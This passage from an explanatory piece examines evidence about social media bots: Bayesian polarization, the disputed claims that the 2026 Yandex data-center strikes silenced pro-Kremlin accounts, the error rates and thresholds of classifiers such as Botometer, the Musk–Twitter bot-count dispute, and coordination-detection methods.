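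Plain distrust of the group would not lower the second reader's estimate. Someone who thinks the group publishes whatever its donors want, regardless of the facts, must consider the report equally likely whether or not the accusation is true, so the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 30%. Partial distrust weakens the evidence but can't bring the ratio below 1. For example, a reader might see an even chance that the group is as reliable as the first reader believes or that it accuses 40% of all surges at random. That reader's ratio is 2.4, and their estimate rises to 51%.

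To become less suspicious, the second reader has to believe that the group misleads systematically. For example, the reader may think that it exists to discredit genuine protests and ignores fake ones run by its friends. But then, if the group had investigated the surge and not called it organized, the reader's suspicion should have risen from 30% to 36%.

Two readers who trust a report completely can still move apart if their background assumptions differ. Suppose the report establishes that most accounts in a surge belong to members of one trade union. A reader who thinks the union's leaders write posts for their members will see this as a sign of organization. Another may know that the issue affects these workers most and expect them to post about it unprompted.

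### When polarization is rational

When two people with opposing beliefs see the same data and both become more confident, psychologists have often regarded this as irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that people who follow Bayes' rule must sometimes respond this way. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces and Bob thinks Jones does, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

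Two people may agree on how all the relevant facts affect one another and differ only in their prior beliefs. The same evidence can't move them in opposite directions if it depends only on the disputed claim. It can if another factor also affects the evidence directly, not just through the claim.

Jern and his coauthors applied this to a famous 1979 experiment, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters crime. Both groups became more confident in their views. In the model, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters crime, but only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob puts these chances at 20% and 80%. If the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer. If they are wrong, their bias makes each study as uninformative as a coin toss.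 Two studies will therefore conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong, so a conflict makes it more likely that the experts are wrong. Because Alice and Bob each expect the experts to disagree with them, both take the conflict as support for their own view. Alice's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

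People who argue about fake accounts may reason in a similar way. A partisan who believes that disinformation researchers are biased against her side could read two conflicting analyses of a surge and reasonably become more confident.

Jern and colleagues did not show that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like this, because nobody had recorded what they assumed about experts. For a more controlled test, they told 417 online participants about a patient who had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed them a chart of how common each disease was. The participants judged which class was more likely, saw two contradictory test results, and judged again. In one version, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more certain, because the result against their first answer pointed to a rare disease. Among participants who were told that the tests couldn't both be right,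 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group whose test results favored neither class. Among those who weren't told this, more people became less certain (40%) than more certain. The participants' assumptions clearly mattered, but many participants didn't follow Bayes' rule.

### Looking harder for flaws on one side

The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different defense of polarization in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People examine evidence more closely when it contradicts their views, and often find real flaws in it. Someone who has found a flaw has more information than someone who hasn't, and is right to give the evidence less weight. Scientists also spend more time on results that contradict a well-tested theory than on results that fit it.

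A report may accuse accounts on one side of coordinating because they posted in the same second. A supporter of that side may look into it and find that the accounts all used the same scheduling app, which is a good reason to doubt the report. The same person may accept a report about the other side without checking whether it has the same flaw.

The main objection is that people who check hostile reports more carefully will miss more of the flaws in friendly ones. If they know they do this, they should assume that friendly reports contain flaws they haven't found, and make some allowance for them. Kelly accepted that awareness of this habit should make people less confident, so his defense works best for people who don't realize what they are doing. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby also argues that people can polarize without being irrational, but he accepts that the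 echo chambers this can produce are often a problem for the group.

### Signs of motivated reasoning

Background assumptions can justify many responses that look like motivated reasoning, which means steering toward the conclusion one wants. But Jern and colleagues identified one pattern that no assumptions can excuse, in which a person grows surer of a belief whatever the evidence turns out to be. A gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green, is not learning from the spins.

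The second reader of the report passes this test. By that reader's own estimates, the group had a 34% chance of calling the surge organized, which would lower the reader's probability to 18%, and a 66% chance of not doing so, which would raise it to 36%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 30%, where the reader began. Under Bayes' rule this average always equals the starting probability, so nobody who follows the rule can expect evidence to push them in a particular direction. A partisan who would have become surer that the surge was genuine whatever the group published has violated the rule.

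Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization*, against Jern and colleagues, that the chess and death penalty examples can explain why people diverge but not why they diverge so predictably. People can often predict which way their opinions will shift, for instance after they join a group of like-minded people. Standard Bayesian reasoning rules this out, whatever their background beliefs. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how a rational person should respond to it. Evidence about fake accounts is often ambiguous in this sense. If Dorst is right, a predictable reaction is a reason to suspect irrationality but doesn't prove it.

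It helps to ask whether people held the relevant assumption before they needed it. A reader who has long believed that a group smears protesters, and who also doubts its reports about the other party, is more credible than one who first calls the group biased when it criticizes an ally. Researchers could test this by asking readers how likely the group is to reach each verdict, then randomly varying which verdict they see. Readers who follow Bayes' rule should change their beliefs by the amount their own answers imply.

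### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026, many people drew conclusions about political accounts from evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ukrainian drones had hit three data centers owned by Yandex, a technology company often called Russia's Google. *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) places the strikes in Sasovo on October 8, the Kaluga region on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. They disrupted services including ride-hailing, payments and cloud computing. A public dashboard from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to about 0.4% of its recent peak.

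Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities supporting the German far-right party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views, according to *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* by Graphika, a company that maps online communities.

*The Probably Fake Russian Troll Exodus* (Heer, 2026) lists the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the historian Timothy Snyder among the well-known people who repeated the story. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told a security conference in Warsaw that it had become "a little easier to breathe" on social media because there were fewer bots. *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex's data centers* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to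 protect elections.

The Cloudflare chart was authentic, but it mostly measured Yandex's search crawlers, the programs that index web pages. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026), for example, told Ukrainian readers that it showed a sharp fall in activity by disinformation bots. The word "bot" had caused the same confusion that Gorwa and Guilbeault described in 2018. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that the chart covered requests from openly identified bots to websites that use Cloudflare. Social media bots imitate people, and Cloudflare can hardly detect them.

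Crawlers stop whenever Yandex goes offline. The chart would have looked the same whether every pro-AfD bot had stopped or none had, so for anyone who already knew about the outage, it had a likelihood ratio of about 1. In a version with 674,000 views, someone had added Reform UK's logo and written that the party's traffic had collapsed, though the chart contained no data about the party.

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a second chart, this one on the right subject. It showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then by 56%, which he wrote was telling if confirmed. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim the next day. But the chart didn't include a platform or source, and Heer reports that nobody knew where it came from.

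Other users took the same outage as evidence against a different set of opponents. i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026) reports that they pointed to a drop in posts on X containing phrases such as "Free Palestine" and "Genocide". Researchers noticed that some graphs of the drop included a day that hadn't ended. The count for an unfinished day is usually low whether or not any bots have gone offline.

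Experts interviewed for Combs's *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (2026) thought that people had started to "see what they wanted to see", which fits the tendency to suspect that opponents' posts come from bots. DiResta (2026) notes in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the other support for the story that the bots had gone silent was people reporting that social media felt more pleasant. Someone who has just heard that the bots are gone may well notice a quiet hour they would otherwise have overlooked.

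### What researchers measured after the strikes

Graphika compared the Sunday of the third strike with the Sunday before. Posts in AfD-related communities fell 4%, from 42,040 by 1,037 accounts to 40,365 by 1,022 accounts. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. None of the communities named in the viral posts had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters.

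These counts are strong evidence against a collapse, since a 56% fall would have left about 18,500 posts. They are much weaker evidence against a small effect, because fake accounts that wrote a tenth of the posts could have stopped completely without pushing the total outside its normal range. The counts also don't show that the remaining accounts were genuine. An operation that used servers elsewhere would have kept posting, so people who took the supposed silence as proof of Russian control and people who took continued posting as proof of authenticity would both have been mistaken.

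Other monitors also found little change. Maldita.es' *Preguntas y respuestas de la caída de los servidores Yandex* (2026) quotes several who saw no unusual fall in the accounts they followed. In *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, Vivdych (2026) reports that LetsData, a company that tracks disinformation, found the networks' activity followed its usual weekly pattern. LetsData's director of threat intelligence, Roman Osadchuk, did see a moderate dip in posts by both bots and real users over the weekend. In *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*, Fornusek (2026) reports that he considered it a coincidence. Fewer weekend staff at a troll farm or technical problems at the companies that run the operations could explain the dip. Poland's state research network NASK recorded no significant decrease in activity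 by disinformation accounts between September 30 and October 11.

Two Ukrainian studies reached different results. The state-run Center for Countering Disinformation examined 26 topics on Ukrainian Facebook and Telegram from October 6 to 12. Messages from suspicious accounts fell by 83.6% on October 8 and by 42.6% on October 12, according to *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua. The Center pointed out that these falls followed strikes that completely shut down a Yandex data center, while the strike in Kaluga only damaged one and caused no new fall.

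This is better evidence than the Cloudflare chart, because it concerns social media accounts and could have turned out differently. But the data begin only two days before the first strike, too late to show how much activity normally varies. The Kaluga strike came a day after the 83.6% fall, when little activity remained. The center also belongs to the government that ordered the strikes, and it selected accounts for signs of inauthentic behavior without confirmation of who ran them.

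According to *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026), the second study, by the group CAT-UA, found that pro-Kremlin messages declined on three of five topics on October 8 and 11. In the government center's data, however, activity on October 11 was higher than before the strikes. The two studies followed different topics, so both may be accurate, but they clearly agree only about October 8.

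The outage could have had a limited effect on Russian operations in Ukraine even though Western communities showed no change. Graphika saw the clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces. But the outage may also have kept ordinary Russian speakers offline, so those declines don't necessarily mean that bots had stopped.

Osadchuk said nobody can reliably chart bot and troll activity across several platforms without the platforms' internal data, which outsiders did not have. The Polish minister Tomasz Siemoniak said his country's internal security service had told him of a "radical decline" in Russian bot activity, but nobody published the figures. People outside the service could judge this claim only by how far they trusted the minister and the service. Those who distrusted both and had no other information had no reason to change their minds in either direction.

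## How bot classifiers work and how often they flag real people

People who want firmer evidence than their own impression of an account often use a bot classifier, a program that scores how much an account resembles known bots. The best known was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University ran to score Twitter accounts. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide by three of its developers, reports that it received about a quarter of a million queries a day. Social scientists used it to count bots in election debates, and Elon Musk's lawyers used it to argue that Twitter had misled him. It had legitimate uses, but its classifications of single accounts were unreliable, and a small change in how someone used it could reverse a finding.

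### From labeled accounts to a verdict

Botometer used supervised machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns that separate examples already labeled, in this case as bot or human. The developers trained version 4 on 14 collections of Twitter accounts, with about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans in total. People labeled some of the accounts after looking at them. Other labels were based on the accounts' source, so celebrities were labeled human and followers bought from a vendor were labeled bots. Nearly half of the bots were spam accounts that linked to pornographic sites.

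To score a new account, the program downloaded the account's 200 latest tweets and tweets that mentioned it. It converted these into more than 1,000 numbers, called features, which described the account's profile, contacts, timing, language and mood. The features included the length of the username and the number of adjectives in the tweets.

The features then went into a random forest, a large set of simple decision rules. Each rule used a few features and counted as one vote for "bot" or "human", and the votes produced a score between 0 and 1. Version 4 combined several forests, one for each type of bot in the training data and one for humans.

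To label accounts, users still had to choose a threshold and call every account above it a bot. A score of 0.7 means only that the account looks more like the training bots than one that scores 0.3, though many users read it as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. Scores also changed as accounts posted new tweets. Tech Monitor reported that Musk's account scored four out of five on one day and 0.5 on another.

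### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

The chance that a flagged account really is fake is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. It depends on the test's sensitivity (S), its false positive rate (F) and the base rate of fakes among the accounts tested (B):

PPV = (S × B) / [S × B + F × (1 − B)]

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are fake and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all accounts that are genuine but flagged. The table applies the formula to a classifier that flags 90% of fake accounts and 10% of genuine ones.

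| Base rate | Fakes flagged per 1,000 accounts | Genuine accounts flagged per 1,000 | Total share flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 11% | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 14% | 32% |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 22% | 61% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 74% | 97% |

A flag from this classifier is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 9. But at a base rate of 5%, two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people. An analyst who treated the flagged share as the bot share would report 14% bots instead of 5%. The last row has about the same base rate as the net neutrality docket, where very few of this classifier's flags would have been wrong.

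An analyst who knows a classifier's error rates can correct the count. If the classifier flags a share S of fake accounts, F of genuine accounts, and R of all accounts, then the share of accounts that are fake is (R − F) / (S − F). With S at 90% and F at 10%, a flagged share of 14% means that 5% of accounts are fake. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in F. If the classifier actually flags 14% of genuine accounts, the same result would be expected from a group with no fakes.

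Real error rates have been at least this high in some tests. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) classified nearly 14 million active English-speaking Twitter accounts and estimated that 9% to 15% were bots. According to Ferrara's survey *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), their classifier flagged 15% of the humans in the test set and missed 11% of the bots. At those rates, only about half of the flagged accounts would be bots even if 15% of all accounts were bots, and a population with no bots would appear to have 15%.

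For at least some of their models, the false positive rate among ordinary users must have been lower than that, since those models flagged only 9% of accounts in total. But Varol and colleagues pointed out that sophisticated bots may fool the people who label accounts, so even 15% could be too low.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Lowering the threshold catches more bots but also flags more humans. If 100 of 1,000 accounts score above 0.76 and 300 score above 0.43, an analyst using the higher threshold can report that 10% are bots, and one using the lower threshold can report 30%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, note that Pew Research Center chose 0.43 for a study that concluded that automated accounts posted two-thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. Keller and Klinger chose 0.76 when they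 estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots. The two studies examined different accounts, so the threshold can't explain the whole gap, but each estimate would have been different with the other study's threshold.

The choice of threshold can even change which of two groups seems to have more bots, so two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same scores without either making a calculation error. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and another 2,000 about Apple's shares. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a significantly larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, they posted a significantly smaller share. Many scores in the cryptocurrency discussions were around 0.6, while more of those in the Apple discussion were close to 1.

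Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call it circular to count bots by applying a threshold to Botometer scores. Under Bayes' rule, the score at which an account is more likely a bot than a human depends on how common bots are. Researchers who choose a threshold therefore implicitly assume how common bots are, which is what the study was meant to find.

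This criticism is fair when a study chooses a threshold because the result looks plausible. It is weaker against researchers who hand-label a random sample of the accounts they are studying, because they can estimate the error rates at any threshold and correct for them. Varol and colleagues took an intermediate approach, choosing the threshold that classified the most labeled accounts correctly. About a third of those accounts were bots, so the threshold was probably too low for a population with fewer bots.

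### Tests on accounts with known owners

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that a person could easily classify. The humans were members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and the bots were mostly self-declared, such as those in an online directory of creative bots. The researchers also included the labeled accounts from Varol and colleagues, which the developers had used to train Botometer. They collected daily scores for all 4,134 accounts from March to June 2019.

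In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC does not depend on the share of accounts that are bots. The last column gives the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, assuming that 15% of accounts are bots.

| Humans | Bots | AUC | Average PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians | Mostly English-language | 0.93 | 79% |
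| Accounts from the training data | Accounts from the training data | 0.86 | 58% |
| German politicians | Mostly English-language | 0.77 | 30% |
| German politicians | German-language | 0.76 | 27% |
| All | All | 0.85 | 50% |

At Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts in the combined data would be human, and the classifier would miss about 80% of the bots. For German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, 76% of the flagged accounts would be human. These figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged only 5% or 6% of the politicians. Most of the flagged accounts were still human because it caught only about a tenth of the bots. A low false positive rate therefore doesn't ensure that most flagged accounts are bots if the classifier also has low sensitivity.

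Scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the mostly English-language bots scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on another, as did 7% of the German politicians and fewer than 1% of the American ones. Someone who repeated a study a week later could therefore have classified different accounts as bots.

Botometer's developers responded that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts automatically appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. The scores came from the version of the classifier that ignores language, so inactivity may explain the poor German results better than language does. The developers later added accounts from this study to the training data for version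 4, which performed better overall but can't be fairly tested on those accounts.

Before that study, Gallwitz and Kreil had run a simpler check for the German news service Tagesspiegel Background, described in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*. At a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point display, equivalent to 0.5, Botometer flagged 60 of 515 accounts of members of the German parliament (12%), seven of 68 Nobel laureates (10%) and a third of 396 employees of the German press agency dpa. They also contacted the three followers of a Berlin research institute with the highest scores, all 4.8 or above. All three replied, and they were real people: a professor, a scientist and a publisher's reader.

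Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that false positives could fully explain Keller and Klinger's 9.9%. Their check doesn't establish this, because it used a much lower threshold than Keller and Klinger's 0.76. If Botometer misclassified real party followers at 0.76 as often as it did German politicians, false positives would account for a little over half of the 9.9%. The true share could be larger, since many people who follow a political party rarely tweet, and the accounts Botometer misjudged seem to be inactive ones.

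Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object that public figures are a poor test because social media teams usually manage their accounts. This is a good reason not to apply the 12% to everyone on Twitter. They also count any partly automated account as a bot, so under their definition it could be correct to flag a politician whose staff schedule her tweets. A reader would still be wrong to take the flag to mean that no real person was behind the account.

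### Why 99% accuracy was bad news

Developers usually test classifiers on benchmark datasets, which are public collections of labeled accounts. Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems* describes how MIT researchers downloaded one of these datasets, ran an off-the-shelf model on it and immediately got 99% accuracy. They had expected a hard problem, and one of the researchers, Zachary Schutzman, said they assumed they had "done something wrong."

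*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on one of the most widely used datasets, a single yes-or-no question could separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One such question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had contacted people who tweeted about earthquakes. The answer therefore showed which project had collected an account, not whether software controlled it.

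Other datasets had similar shortcuts. In one, checking only whether Twitter had verified an account classified accounts correctly 82% of the time, partly because the dataset's creators had automatically labeled verified accounts as human. Across all the benchmarks, rules with at most four successive questions were 71% to 98% accurate.

Nobody would use the earthquake rule on political accounts, but a classifier with a thousand features can rely on a similar quirk of its training data without anyone noticing. To see whether this mattered, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each in turn. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. The classifiers scored between 52% and 62% on seven datasets and between 77% and 84% on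 the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

Botometer's developers, Yang and colleagues, report an AUC of 0.99 for version 4, but they measured it on accounts from the same collections they had used for training, including the one with the earthquake tweets. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's 0.85, although for an older version, is probably closer to the performance a user would have seen.

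Cresci and colleagues consider the MIT study unfair. They argue that a rule made for one dataset will compete well there against a general detector, and that every collection of bots has peculiarities because one operator's bots resemble each other. They also complain that the study ignored other methods and presented known problems as new. These objections limit what the study proves about any particular detector, but they don't make the benchmark scores more informative. Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

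### What Botometer's developers recommended

Yang and colleagues advised researchers to compare the whole distribution of bot scores in one group with that in a suitable comparison group, instead of counting the accounts above a threshold. If a study needed a threshold, they recommended choosing it by hand-labeling some accounts from the same data, or at least repeating the analysis with several thresholds. They also suggested scoring accounts soon after collecting the tweets, before the scores changed or Twitter suspended the accounts.

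For users who wanted a probability, Botometer also supplied the complete automation probability, which combines the score with an assumption about how common bots are. In the developers' example, 90% of accounts that score at least 0.96 are bots. They call the remaining 10% a "false positive rate", but it is the share of flagged accounts that are human, or one minus the PPV. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that are flagged. If that rate were 10% and 5% of all accounts were bots, the PPV would be only about 34% even if the classifier caught every bot.

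The 90% figure also holds only if the assumed base rate is right. If the developers had assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, the figure would fall to about 73% in a discussion where only 5% were.

Yang and colleagues warned against using Botometer in arguments. Some users had been calling people they disagreed with bots and citing the scores as proof. Yang and colleagues called this a misuse, because any classifier mislabels some individuals and an automated account isn't necessarily deceptive.

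### Whether the errors favor one political side

Comparing bot shares between groups is safer than counting bots, but only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. Suppose 5% of accounts on each side of a debate are bots and the classifier catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 8% of genuine accounts on one side and 12% on the other, it will report bot shares of about 12% and 16%. A reader would conclude that one side had a third more bots, although the shares were equal.

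There are two reasons to suspect such a difference. First, Hays and colleagues point out that political bot bias may also affect the people who label accounts. If most labelers for a dataset lean the same way, a classifier trained on their labels may reproduce their bias. Second, one of Botometer's training sets consisted of 62 automated accounts that a single person ran to amplify right-wing influence in the United States, so Botometer might flag genuine conservatives with similar habits. But these accounts are a tiny part of the training data and may have had a negligible effect on the final scores.

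None of the tests above compared false positive rates by party. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data would allow this comparison, since every politician's party is public, but with only 27 false positives the result would be very imprecise, and it would apply only to politicians. A better study would need many ordinary users from each side whom researchers had confirmed to be real without relying on their posts.

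Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) estimated that the United States had the highest share of bots in its political community, and that English-speaking countries were generally above average. This may be true, or the method may make different mistakes in different languages.

### How Musk and Twitter counted different accounts

In April 2022, Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion. He then accused the company of publishing misleading figures about bots and refused to complete the purchase (Varol, 2022, *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*), and Twitter sued him.

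Twitter (2022) told a court that it had estimated false or spam accounts at fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users". Twitter counts an account as one of these users if it is logged in on a given day through Twitter's website, apps that can show ads, or paid products. For the estimate, human reviewers examined about 100 randomly chosen accounts a day, or 9,000 a quarter, using private data as well as public posts.

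Musk replied in the Musk Parties' *Defendants' Verified Counterclaims, Answer, and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiff's Verified Complaint* (2022), mocking the sample as less than 0.00005% of daily users. This objection was weak because an estimate near 5% from a random sample of 9,000 has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, however many users there are. The reviewers' judgment was more open to criticism. If they missed half of the fakes, the estimate would be half the true figure no matter how many accounts they checked. Twitter had warned in its disclosure that the estimate involved "significant judgment" and that the real number could be higher.

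Musk's side ran Botometer on "visible accounts", those that publicly tweet, retweet or like, and found that a third of them might have been false or spam in early July. It said that visible accounts made up about 30% of Twitter's daily users. It therefore claimed that at least 10% of daily users were false or spam, even if everyone who only read tweets was genuine, which was at least double Twitter's figure.

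| Source | Estimate | Accounts counted | What counted as a bot or fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Under 5% | Monetizable daily users | A human reviewer's judgment of "false or spam" |
| Musk Parties | 33% | Accounts that publicly tweet, retweet or like | A Botometer score above a threshold |
| Musk Parties | At least 10% | Monetizable daily users | The same, with every less visible account assumed genuine |
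| Varol and colleagues | 9–15% | Active English-speaking accounts | A score above a threshold |

Twitter answered that many of the visible accounts were not among its daily users, so the step from 33% to 10% was invalid. For example, a bot that posts earthquake alerts through Twitter's software interface would appear in Musk's data and probably get a high bot score. It isn't fake or spam, and it isn't a monetizable user if nobody logs in to it through an app. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), Yang and Menczer wrote that Twitter seemed to be counting fake accounts, spammers and malicious bots together, while it was unclear what Musk meant to count.

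Yang also told the BBC that Musk's 33% "doesn't mean anything" because it depended on the choice of threshold, The Independent reported. Musk's own consultants had produced lower estimates, 11% from Cyabra and 5.3% from CounterAction, according to Twitter's lawyers, whom Business Insider quotes. Ferrara, who worked with Musk's side, later averaged the published studies and got about 12.5%. The average doesn't resolve the dispute, because the studies used different definitions and counted different accounts.

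Musk asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to make Twitter hand over information that would verify the 5% figure. He bought the company in October 2022, before a trial could settle the question.

Soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk put two decisions to a vote of its users. In the first poll, 51.8% voted to reinstate Donald Trump, and in the second, 57.5% voted for Musk to step down as chief executive. Tan and colleagues estimated that 8% to 14% of the accounts that liked, retweeted or commented on the polls were bots, and suggested that bots could have changed both outcomes. Their figures support this only for the first poll. Even if bots had cast 14% of the votes in the second and all had sided with the majority, 50.6% of the remaining voters would still have wanted Musk to go. The estimate also covers only accounts that reacted publicly, which may not be typical of those that voted.

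### Commercial estimates in the news

News outlets often get their figures from companies that sell bot detection. GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets* reported that roughly 20% of the accounts interacting with Musk's posts about the 2024 US election were bots. Cyabra, a firm Musk had hired two years earlier, produced the estimate with GZERO by analyzing five of his posts.

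The story uses "bots" and "fake accounts" interchangeably, so the 20% could include false profiles that people run by hand. The accuracy of Cyabra's method is also uncertain, since KVIA reported in 2022 that the firm's confidence was at most about 80%. If that meant the method wrongly flagged one in five genuine accounts, it would produce the 20% figure even if every account belonged to a real Musk fan. If it meant that four in five flagged accounts were fake, then about 16% of the accounts in the story were fake, plus any fake accounts the method missed.

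Brahmy, who runs the firm, told KVIA that its algorithms would probably flag his own grandmother because she jumps between topics, posts at unusual hours and makes grammatical mistakes. If many of Musk's genuine supporters post like that, they would also raise the number of flagged accounts. Applying the same method to other politicians' posts would help show whether 20% was unusual.

Outsiders can check a firm's estimate of bot activity only if the firm identifies the accounts it counted as bots. The German company Botswatch claimed that social bots had written 28% of tweets about a United Nations agreement on migration, and the German media covered the claim widely. Gallwitz and Kreil asked the company for details of the accounts, but it refused, citing data privacy.

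### What classifiers can still do

Most research on bots used Twitter because its data were free. The company, by then called X, ended free access for researchers in 2023. Reddit also restricted access, and Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In a 2025 revision of their article, Cresci and colleagues write that researchers can't easily collect new examples of bots, and that even a good classifier is hard to use at scale if it needs hundreds of recent posts from every account. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to share some data with researchers, but Cresci and colleagues found the resulting programs limited and the application process opaque.

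Researchers can still use classifiers on old data, since one simplified version of Botometer needs only the profile information stored with each archived tweet. They can also use a classifier to choose accounts for a person to investigate, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend. A false positive then takes some of the investigator's time instead of adding a real person to a published count of bots.

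Platform removals have supported some past findings. Cresci and colleagues cite cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots, and others in which platforms independently removed accounts that matched the researchers' findings. These removals are a useful check because platforms have better evidence than outsiders, including IP addresses and phone numbers, but they don't show how many genuine accounts the researchers flagged.

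Because individual accounts are hard to judge, some researchers look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike. This method can reveal paid trolls as well as bots, since it doesn't depend on whether software or a person writes the posts.

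## How coordination is inferred and when ordinary activity looks the same

To detect coordination, researchers record what accounts did, connect those that did the same things at about the same time, and look for groups with many connections. This can expose an operation in which every account looks normal by itself. But people who support the same cause also tend to do the same things at the same time. Researchers therefore need a null model, a statistical description of how similarly accounts would act if nobody were coordinating them. They have not agreed on one, and two reasonable null models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same accounts.

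### From shared actions to a suspicious group

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, describes four steps that most detectors follow. First, the analyst chooses a set of accounts, such as everyone who used a certain hashtag. Second, the analyst links any two accounts that took the same action on the same thing, such as reposting the same post or sharing the same article. The more such actions two accounts have in common, the stronger their link. Third, the analyst removes the weak links. Fourth, an algorithm divides the remaining network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. Two accounts can have a strong link in this coordination network without following or replying to each other, so the method can expose operators who avoid visible ties.

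Popular articles create a problem, because thousands of unconnected people share them. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, start from a formula for collaboration between scientists. The strength of the link between accounts u and v is:

w(u, v) = Σ 1 / (nᵢ − 1)

The sum covers every item i that both accounts shared, and nᵢ is the number of accounts that shared it. If only two accounts shared an article, it adds 1 to the strength of their link. If 1,001 accounts shared it, it adds 0.001 to the link between any two of them. The researchers also give less weight to actions further apart in time.

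Many other researchers compare only actions that occur within a set time window of each other. In the studies that Mannocci and colleagues surveyed, the windows ranged from one second to 11 days. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested seven window lengths between ten seconds and one day on 14 known operations. Short windows often produced groups made up almost entirely of operation accounts, but for some operations they rarely did. Longer windows revealed slower coordination but also included more ordinary users who had reposted the same posts. An analyst using a ten-second window could easily have noticed an operation linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but would probably have missed one linked to Armenia.

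Panayiotou and colleagues also found that the strength of the links inside a group poorly predicted whether its members belonged to the operation. Analysts still use link strength to decide which links to keep, and Mannocci and colleagues report that the cutoff is typically arbitrary.

### Why genuine supporters look coordinated

Some genuine groups coordinate openly. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit organized to buy shares in the retailer GameStop and caused large losses for hedge funds that had bet against it. The K-pop fans who flooded hashtags in 2020 would probably also have formed a dense group in a coordination network.

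People can act alike without any plan. Supporters of a politician see the same new post at the same moment, and many repost it within minutes. People in the same time zone who check their phones over breakfast are often active at about the same time. Both habits create links between accounts, and someone who follows politics closely will collect hundreds of them.

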